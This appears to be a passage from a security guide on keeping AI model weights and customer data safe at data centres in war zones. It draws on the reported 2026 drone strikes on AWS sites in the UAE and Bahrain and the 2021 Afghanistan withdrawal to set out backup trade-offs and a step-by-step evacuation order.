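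Memory clears when it loses power, but not always immediately. Researchers at Princeton University showed in 2008 that ordinary memory chips could hold readable data for seconds or minutes after a power cut, and for longer when cold. If the processor encrypts its memory, the data become unreadable almost immediately because the processor loses the key. Unencrypted GPU memory remains a risk until its contents fade.

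A thief who wants a model loaded in memory has to keep the machine powered while taking it away. This is easier with a battery-powered robot than with a rack of servers that draws 100 kilowatts.

Power cuts also affect honest customers. A server that keeps the key only in memory loses it when the power fails, and can't restart if the network is down too. The developer can instead store the key in a tamper-resistant chip that keeps it through a power cut, but then a thief could also restart the server until the key expired. In a region where the power often fails, the developer has to weigh that risk against the downtime for customers.

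### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon's cloud divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power failure should affect only one. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three zones.

On 1 March 2026, AWS (2026) first reported a "localized power issue" in one of them. Several hours later it explained that objects had struck the data centre at about 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators. AWS said at that point that customers who had spread their applications across zones were unaffected.

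About 17 hours after the first report, more problems appeared, and AWS soon confirmed that a second zone had lost power. AWS's main storage service can survive the total loss of one zone and had worked normally until then. With two zones impaired, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed. The tools customers use to manage their systems were also disrupted while AWS was advising customers to move elsewhere.

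On 2 March, AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed close to a site in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires added to the damage. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. The Guard Corps said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there, a claim on which AWS declined to comment.

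On the first day, AWS expected recovery to take "multiple hours", and on the second, at least a day. By the end of April its estimate was several months. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data and resources "hosted exclusively" in the first UAE zone to be hit. It was still working on the other two zones.

The outcome was worse in Bahrain, where a second zone failed in April and AWS could not restore anything that customers had kept only in that region. The damage exceeded what AWS's services were designed to withstand, even for customers who had used several zones. In May, the database company MongoDB had already warned its customers that they could not recover data held only in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

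Customers in Bahrain had a warning, because the second zone was lost about a month after the first. AWS recommended moving after the first strike, and most customers did. Because a strike on a neighbouring site may be followed by one on its own, a developer with a site in a war zone should leave after the first.

The lists of affected services in both regions include those that store encryption keys, issue temporary credentials and log access. A customer with an intact backup in Europe could still have been unable to read it if the only key was in Bahrain. A developer also can't rely on a region's own tools to revoke access or investigate a loss there, so it needs to keep keys, revocation systems and access logs elsewhere too.

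### More copies, more places to steal from

The strikes are a strong argument for keeping copies in several places, but each copy gives a thief another target. The table uses invented figures of a 5% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of theft per site each year, and assumes that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the data | Chance that a thief gets the data |
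|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% |
| Two copies | 0.25% | 2% |
| Three copies | 0.01% | 3% |

A war can destroy neighbouring sites together. If the chance of that is 3%, a second copy nearby can't bring the risk of loss below 3%, but it still roughly doubles the exposure to theft. A copy in another country adds the same exposure but protects much better against destruction.

Encryption reduces the conflict for backups. A developer can keep encrypted copies in several countries and split the key into three shares, any two of which can restore it. A thief who obtains a backup and one share cannot decrypt it, and a developer who loses one share can still restore the key. With the same invented figures, the chance of losing the key is about 0.7%, and the chance that a thief collects enough shares is 0.03%. Both are lower than with a single copy of the key. This method works for stored files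 but not for a running model.

Weights and customer data need different backup plans. The developer has the original weights at home and can send them again, so it gains little from backing them up in a risky region. Customers' records may exist only in that region, so they need a copy outside it, which a data residency law may forbid. A customer facing such a law should raise the problem with its regulator before a war starts, because the regulator may allow an encrypted backup abroad if the country keeps control of the keys.

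Stronger buildings reduce the risk of destruction without adding copies of the weights. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that UAE officials have hinted at underground data centres, and also mentions drone defences as an option. Either measure would make sites more expensive without protecting the weights if an army captured the building intact.

### The order of work in an evacuation

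Staff may have to leave a site before they finish securing it, so each step should make the site safer even if they don't get to the next one.

| Step | What staff do | If they have to stop there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke | An officer abroad cancels the site's logins and certificates and blocks further key release | Running machines still hold decrypted weights |
| 2. Destroy keys | Staff erase every key stored at the site, including spare copies in safes | The stored files are unreadable, but the weights are still in memory |
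| 3. Stop the machines | Staff shut down the servers and disconnect the backup batteries | The memory clears, but some devices may have been missed |
| 4. Verify | Colleagues abroad test old credentials and check that every machine is offline | Loose drives may remain |
| 5. Account for media | Staff compare drives and backup tapes with the inventory, then remove or shred what they can | The developer knows which items are missing |

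Stopping the machines first would clear the weights from memory sooner, but if staff then had to flee, whoever took over the building could restart the servers with the keys stored there. If the site stores no keys, the developer can revoke key release and cut the power immediately. The officer who revokes access should leave the evacuation team one account that is limited to the remaining steps and expires within hours.

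Before destroying the keys to customers' records, the team has to confirm that a readable backup and its key exist elsewhere. Otherwise, customers could lose as much data to a false alarm as to a missile strike. The team can destroy the keys to the weights without this check because the developer has the original weights.

Removing drives takes far longer than the other steps. At a site with 200 servers and eight drives in each, four people who each remove one drive a minute would need six hours and 40 minutes to remove all 1,600. A developer can't count on having that long, so it should encrypt every drive from the first day and plan to abandon most of them. Staff should not risk their lives to remove drives, and colleagues abroad should be able to carry out the first three steps without anyone in the building.

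An orderly evacuation may also be impossible. At the first UAE site, the fire department cut the power before anyone could have worked through a list. Firefighters, engineers and repair crews need to enter a damaged building, and the developer may not be able to escort them. If the keys are held abroad, the developer can withhold them until it has inspected the machines and counted the drives.

### Equipment left in Afghanistan

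The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 shows how these steps work under pressure. Two days before Kabul fell, the American embassy told its staff to start destroying sensitive papers and electronics. At Kabul airport, troops disabled equipment they couldn't take. General Kenneth McKenzie, who oversaw the withdrawal, said this included 73 aircraft and about 70 armoured vehicles. They kept the airport's rocket defences running until the last minute, then disabled those too. A developer may have a similar problem if a hospital or an emergency service needs its model until the end. The developer should shut down the machines serving those users last and everything else early.

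The withdrawing troops had much less control over equipment that the United States had already given to the Afghan forces. The US Defense Department later estimated that about $7 billion worth of it was still in the country. A developer that gives copies of a model to local partners would have the same problem, because its staff can't shut down machines in buildings they can't enter. In that situation, an evacuation team is less useful than keys that expire unless the developer renews them.

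Small devices are especially easy to lose track of. In 2022 researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, used eBay to buy second-hand American military devices for recording fingerprints and iris scans. One device, last used near Kandahar in 2012, long before the withdrawal, still held the details of 2,632 people on an unencrypted memory card. A developer should therefore count its drives and portable devices regularly while a site is still open, so that during an evacuation staff only have to look for the few that have moved since the last count.
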